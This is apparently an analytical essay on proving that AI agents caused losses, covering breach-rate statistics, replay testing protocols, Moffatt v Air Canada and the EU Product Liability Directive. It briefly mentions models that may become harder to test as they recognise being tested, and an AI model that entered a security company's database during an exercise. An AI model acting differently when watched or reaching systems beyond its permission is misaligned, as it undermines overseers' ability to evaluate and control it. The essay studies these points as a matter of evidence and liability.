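Suppose the supplier's expert runs 300 requests through the updated agent and finds no breaches. If the true breach rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the rate were 0.8 per cent, the chance would be about 9 per cent. The result suggests the rate is probably below 1 per cent, but it could be only just below. At 0.8 per cent, an agent that handled 50,000 requests a month would still commit 400 breaches a month.

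The two experts' results are also hard to reconcile. If the true rate were 3 per cent, the chance of no breaches in 300 runs would be about one in 9,000. The experts almost certainly tested different things, perhaps different versions or different kinds of request, and the tribunal should find out which before deciding whose statistics are better.

### Did the update cause the loss?

The old version also made mistakes, so proving that the agent exceeded 1 per cent does not prove that the update caused the £40,000 refund. In 400 requests, the old version made two mistakes and the new one made 12. If two of the 12 would have happened anyway, the update caused the other ten, or 83 per cent. This share is 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the new risk divided by the old, which is 6 here. A doubled risk gives exactly 50 per cent, so lawyers often ask whether something more than doubled the risk.

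The formula assumes that the test measured the real rates, that nothing except the update changed, and that the disputed refund was typical of the requests tested. It also assumes that the update did not fix any old mistakes. If the update did fix some, fewer than two of the 12 mistakes would have happened without it, and the true probability would be higher than 83 per cent.

The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends on only two breaches by the old version. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio from about 1.35 to 27, which corresponds to a probability of causation between 26 and 96 per cent. The test is fairly clear evidence that the update made the agent worse, but much weaker evidence that it more than doubled the risk.

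The supplier could also object to the comparison with the old version, because it never promised that version's rate of 0.5 per cent, only a maximum of 1 per cent. An agent that barely met the warranty would have made four mistakes in 400, so the breach of warranty accounts for eight of the 12, or 67 per cent, which is still more than half. If the retailer is claiming for all the wrong refunds since March, it may not need to show which ones the update caused, because the tribunal can estimate how many there were above the permitted number.

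Courts disagree about whether a figure like 83 per cent can prove the cause of a single loss. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow*, the claimants blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects that also occur without it. After the US Supreme Court sent the case back, a federal appeals court held in 1995 that the claimants had to show the drug had more than doubled the risk, which their experts could not do. The court added that a smaller increase might be enough when combined with other evidence. In *Landrigan v Celotex* (1992), New Jersey's highest court had already refused to treat doubling as a fixed threshold.

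The UK Supreme Court discussed the test in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). A woman had died of mesothelioma after working at a factory where asbestos exposure raised her risk by 18 per cent. The formula gives only a 15 per cent chance that the factory caused her illness. Her daughter still won because the court applied the special rule from *Fairchild*, under which a material increase in risk is enough. For other kinds of case, Lord Phillips thought doubled risk could sometimes prove causation, while Lord Rodger thought statistics about a group needed support from evidence about the individual.

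Lord Rodger's objection is serious. If the tribunal relied on the 83 per cent figure in every claim, the supplier would pay for all the wrong refunds, including the 17 per cent it did not cause. If the risk had risen by only 90 per cent, the supplier would pay for none of them, although it would have caused nearly half.

An expert in an AI dispute can run the disputed refund request 100 times through each version of the agent, whereas nobody can observe what would have happened to an asbestos patient without the exposure. If the new agent pays out in 70 runs and the old one in two, the tribunal has strong evidence that the update caused this particular refund. If the old agent pays out in 68, the update probably made no difference to this refund, even though it increased mistakes sixfold overall.

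### Whether replays match real use

A replay can differ from the original event in important ways. Chan notes that tests can miss the effects of extremely long conversations, and models may become harder to test as they get better at recognising their situation. A refund agent may also have faced shoppers who had learned which excuses worked, and a test with polite, ordinary requests would not reproduce that pressure.

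In the study by Rhodes and Singer, GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 percentage points lower when the prompts applied pressure than when they made a direct request. Either side could exploit this difference when choosing test prompts, since the supplier would prefer simple requests and the retailer awkward ones. Both sets might be realistic, but neither would show the breach rate in April unless it matched the mix of requests the agent received that month.

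Repeating the same requests can also make a sample look larger than it is. The one-in-a-thousand calculation treats the 400 runs as independent. If the expert had run 40 requests ten times each, a single awkward request could have produced ten of the 12 breaches. The expert would then have learned much more about that request than about the agent's overall breach rate.

### Agreeing the test first

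The experts could prevent most of these arguments by agreeing on a protocol before either of them sees a result, and recording it in a joint statement. For the refund agent, it might provide that:

1. The test will measure how often the updated agent broke the refund policy on April's requests. Where the parties dispute a phrase such as "staff", the experts will report results on both readings, so that the tribunal's ruling does not require a new test.
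2. A neutral person will draw the requests at random from April's logs, and the experts will run each request once through each version.
3. The supplier will provide both versions with their original prompts and settings, and the experts will use recorded responses from the retailer's database. Version attestation, if the supplier has it, will confirm that these are the right versions.
4. Two people will grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. If they disagree about the facts, a third will decide. If they disagree about what the policy means, the tribunal will.
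5. The experts will run the disputed request separately, an equal number of times on each version.
6. The experts will report every run, including any that crashed, and will say beforehand which results would support each side.

The parties also need to agree on the number of runs. Suppose they treat nine or more breaches in 400 runs as good evidence of a breach of warranty. An agent that exactly meets the limit has about a 2 per cent chance of failing this test, but an agent that breaks the policy twice as often as promised has about a 59 per cent chance of passing. With 2,000 runs and a threshold of 30 breaches, the chance of failing the first agent stays at about 2 per cent, and the chance of passing the second falls to about 4 per cent. The extra computing may cost little, but two people would have to read many more answers, so the parties might reasonably accept a smaller test when the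 sum in dispute is small.

If April's logs no longer exist, the experts will have to write the requests themselves. Each side's experts could write half, and they could report the results for each half separately. If the agent fails on both halves, it will not matter much who wrote the requests. If it fails only on the retailer's half, the tribunal will have to decide which half is more like the real requests, using whatever evidence survives about the retailer's customers.

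## Deciding without a proven cause: the EU product liability rules and Moffatt v Air Canada

Comparing two versions of a refund agent requires logs, old software and experts, and many claimants cannot afford it. A tribunal can sometimes skip the comparison, because some legal rules let a claimant win without showing why a system failed.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction six days after booking the first, but the airline refused.

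Rivers (2024) decided the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. He decided it from the documents, without a hearing. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The main evidence about the chatbot was a screenshot. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision does not show whether the chatbot used a language model or a list of scripted answers.

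### Why the chatbot's workings did not matter

Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that the statement was made carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

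The tribunal still had to decide whether the chatbot's answer caused Moffatt's loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice if the chatbot had made clear that the full fare applied. Rivers did not need to know what had caused the chatbot to give that answer.

The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the reasoning. A company can test a chatbot thoroughly and still publish an occasional wrong answer. Rivers relied largely on the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. If Air Canada had produced its test results, he would have had to decide how much testing was reasonable. The cause might then have become relevant, because leaving an out-of-date policy in the chatbot's documents is more careless than failing to catch an error that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

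Rivers awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, which covered $650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees. An expert's report on the chatbot would have cost far more than the claim was worth.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from existing law on pre-programmed tools. In an email to colleagues, the law academic Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially, though he expected many similar cases. The tribunal's approach works best when anyone can check the answer against the company's own policy and the customer has only one company to sue. If Air Canada had tried to recover the money from a chatbot supplier, the two companies would have needed to find out whose mistake it was.

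### Promised results and falling barrels

A contract can also make the cause unimportant by guaranteeing a result. In *MT Højgaard v E.ON* (2017), a contractor built the foundations of two offshore wind farms to an international standard that turned out to contain an error, and the foundations began to fail. The UK Supreme Court held the contractor liable anyway, because the contract also required a design that would last 20 years. Similarly, if the supplier of the retailer in the previous section promised that the refund agent would break the policy in at most 1 per cent of cases, the retailer has to prove the rate of mistakes but not their cause. Few customers can negotiate such a promise, though, and many software contracts limit the damages.

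A claimant without a contract may be able to rely on an older inference called *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool and hit a man in the street. He could not say what had gone wrong inside, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. A court can draw the inference if the defendant controlled the thing that caused the harm and such accidents do not ordinarily happen when people take proper care. The defendant can answer the inference with a plausible explanation that doesn't involve negligence.

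The inference does not suit many AI failures well. One business controlled the warehouse, whereas a developer, an operator and a tool supplier may each control part of an AI agent. Language models also make mistakes even when everyone has been careful, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of negligence than a falling barrel. Canada's Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine as a separate rule in 1998 and told judges to treat these facts as ordinary circumstantial evidence. Judge Selna allowed a related inference in the Toyota litigation, but the jury could infer a defect in the car without finding that Toyota was careless.

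### What the EU directive covers

The European Union has also moved away from carelessness as the test for liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care. It replaces a directive from 1985 and states that software is a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, confirm that software includes AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud.

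A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour, and can't avoid liability by providing a long list of warnings.

The directive entitles people to compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. Financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify by themselves.

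Many of the disputes AI systems might cause therefore fall outside the directive. Moffatt lost only money, and PocketOS is a company that lost business data. The family in *Raine v OpenAI* alleges the kind of harm the directive covers, but is suing in California. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which are liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

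It is also unclear whether the new rules cover harmful advice from a chatbot, because no court has decided the point. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer might argue that its answers are information too. The injured user would reply that the AI system is the product, and that giving dangerous answers makes it unsafe. The user's argument seems better, because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, generates new advice for each reader.

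The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the old rules still govern earlier products. However, a product counts as new if an update substantially modifies it, so the date of a model update could decide which law applies.

### How far the member states have got

One private party generally cannot rely on a directive against another until a member state has turned it into national law, although courts must interpret existing law to fit the directive where they can. The deadline for turning the product liability directive into national law is 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had shown no public progress.

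Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October and that it was published on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. At least four states are therefore ready, and others may have finished since August. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland, though outside the EU, must also implement the directive.

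### Disclosure and the five presumptions

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier with rules on disclosure and with presumptions, which are facts that a court accepts as true unless the defendant disproves them.

Suppose a patient's insulin pump uses an AI model to choose each dose. One night it delivers too much insulin, and the patient goes to hospital with dangerously low blood sugar. The patient sues the maker.

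Under Article 9, the patient first presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Hospital records and the pump's display might be enough. The court must then require the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can make the maker compile data into a new document or present it in a form the patient can understand, and it can restrict who sees trade secrets. The maker can also ask for the patient's evidence, such as a record of meals. Article 9 will be a large change in some countries. According to Reed Smith, the Belgian government has acknowledged that it goes further than Belgium's existing rules.

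Article 10 contains the presumptions.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes | How the maker might respond |
|---|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The pump was defective | Prove by other evidence that it was safe |
| The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective | Dispute the breach, since a pump without the safety the law requires is defective anyway |
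| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | The pump was defective | Show that somebody had tampered with it |
| The pump was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm | Show that another drug lowered the patient's blood sugar |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Show that proof is not so difficult, or that another cause is more convincing |

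If the pump gave ten times the usual dose for no apparent reason, the patient could rely on an obvious malfunction. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. This resembles the old inference from the falling barrel, except that it doesn't require anyone to have been careless. If the dose was only 30 per cent too high, the patient would probably need the last presumption, because a doctor might have chosen the same dose.

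To use that presumption, the patient must argue that proof is excessively difficult but need not prove the difficulty. Under the recitals, a claimant need not explain an AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. The patient must still show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a word the directive does not define. Many European courts normally require a high degree of probability, so the lower standard could help claimants there considerably. In Ireland, where claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not, the presumption may add little unless "likely" means less than that.

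The maker can also avoid liability entirely by proving that the defect probably arose after the pump left its control, unless the defect came from an update it supplied. Another defence applies if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The maker would usually have to identify the defect before using this defence, so the cause may become central again. Member states can limit this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

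### Whether presumptions bring out the evidence

The best argument for the presumptions is that they put pressure on whoever has the evidence to disclose it. Criminal courts presumed that Horizon was working properly, which left sub-postmasters to find faults recorded in Fujitsu's files. Under the directive, a maker that withholds such files risks having the court presume a defect. The sub-postmasters could not have used the directive, because their losses were financial.

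A maker might escape the pressure to disclose evidence by keeping no records. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the directive leaves penalties for non-disclosure to national law. A company that routinely deleted its logs before the patient complained could say it had disclosed everything it had. A missing log leads to a presumption of defect only if the law required the product to keep one, and the AI Act's logging duties do not apply yet.

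The presumptions also won't always prevent a contest between experts. If the maker's expert testifies that the dose was reasonable, the patient will probably need an expert to reply. But that expert can address a narrower question, such as whether the dose fitted the recorded blood sugar, without tracing the error to particular weights or training data. A patient whose pump gave ten times the usual dose might not need an expert at all, unless the maker had a good explanation.

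The risk is that a company pays for harm it did not cause. Suppose 100 patients fall ill after using the pump, the pump caused 40 of the illnesses, and nobody can tell which. If each patient must show that the pump was more likely than not to blame, they all lose, including the 40 it harmed. If a court treats 40 per cent as "likely", they all win, and the maker pays 60 people it did not harm. In this example, the second rule produces 60 mistakes and the first produces 40. Defenders of the second rule can reply that the maker decides what the pump records, so it can reduce the mistakes by keeping better logs. That reply is good only if an available record could have separated the two groups.

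### The second dispute, between the companies

If a loss might have come from a tool, the model's weights or a setting, and a different company is responsible for each, a claimant may be unable to prove a case against any of them. The directive would often solve that problem for an injured person. A manufacturer is liable for defective components that it built into its product, so if all three parts were within the pump maker's control, the patient could recover damages from it without knowing which one failed. The patient could also sue a component's maker, but would have to show that the component was defective.

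The pump maker would still want its money back from whoever supplied the faulty part. The directive allows such claims but leaves the rules to national law, and it does not say how to divide the loss. Articles 9 and 10 are written for people claiming compensation for their injuries, so they may not help the maker against its own supplier. The maker could then have to prove what the patient did not have to prove, against a model developer that holds the weights and training data. Reed Smith advises companies to use their contracts to secure access to the information they might need to defend a claim.

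The loss may also stay with a company that did nothing wrong. If a small software firm supplied the faulty part, the pump maker may have agreed in advance not to recover the compensation from that firm, which the directive permits. If a hospital's mistake contributed to the overdose, the maker of a defective pump still owes the patient the same amount. It can seek a reduction only if the patient was also at fault.

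Under this arrangement, the patient does not have to wait while the companies argue, and the companies are better able than the patient to pay for experts. But the companies may settle privately, or decide that finding the cause would cost more than the loss.

If a tribunal decides a case without establishing the cause, the fault may remain. After Moffatt complained, Air Canada said it had noted the problem to update the chatbot. The decision doesn't explain what was wrong, so another airline with the same software could not learn much from it. A company that expects to keep paying has a financial reason to investigate, but not to publish the results. The recitals to the EU rules let a court find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. If courts treat a model version as a production series, one patient's proof could help everybody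 harmed by that version. Somebody would still have to prove the defect in the first case, and a presumption might not be enough.

### The argument over the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. According to a draft from the Council of the European Union, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach influenced what the AI system did. The directive could have helped with losses that product liability doesn't cover, such as those caused by discrimination in recruitment software. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

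Supporters of the withdrawn AI liability rules want them back. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a parliamentary debate in October 2026. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development.

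Claude Mythos 5 entered a security company's database during an exercise. A company in that position could not use the Product Liability Directive to recover its own losses. A developer can also avoid liability under the directive by proving that it did not market the product or put it into service.

Opponents of a new law say Europe has enough rules. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari argued in the same debate that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* These arguments do not fully answer the law's supporters, because the AI Act regulates companies but does not itself give their victims a right to compensation. A better argument is that the Product Liability Directive has not yet been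 tried, and courts may show which gaps matter most.

Industry is worried about the presumptions already agreed. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on Article 10. Participants at a Brussels meeting in March 2026 warned that different national versions could divide the single market and increase the risk of litigation. They have some reason for concern, as Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", although the directive does not expressly let states change that threshold. Guidance on what "likely" means would help patients as well as manufacturers.

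Even if the AI Liability Directive were revived, a business whose files an agent had deleted would still have to prove that the developer or operator was careless, and would often need an expert to do it. A new law extending the disclosure rules to ordinary commercial losses would help the business most, because its expert could then work from the other side's records.
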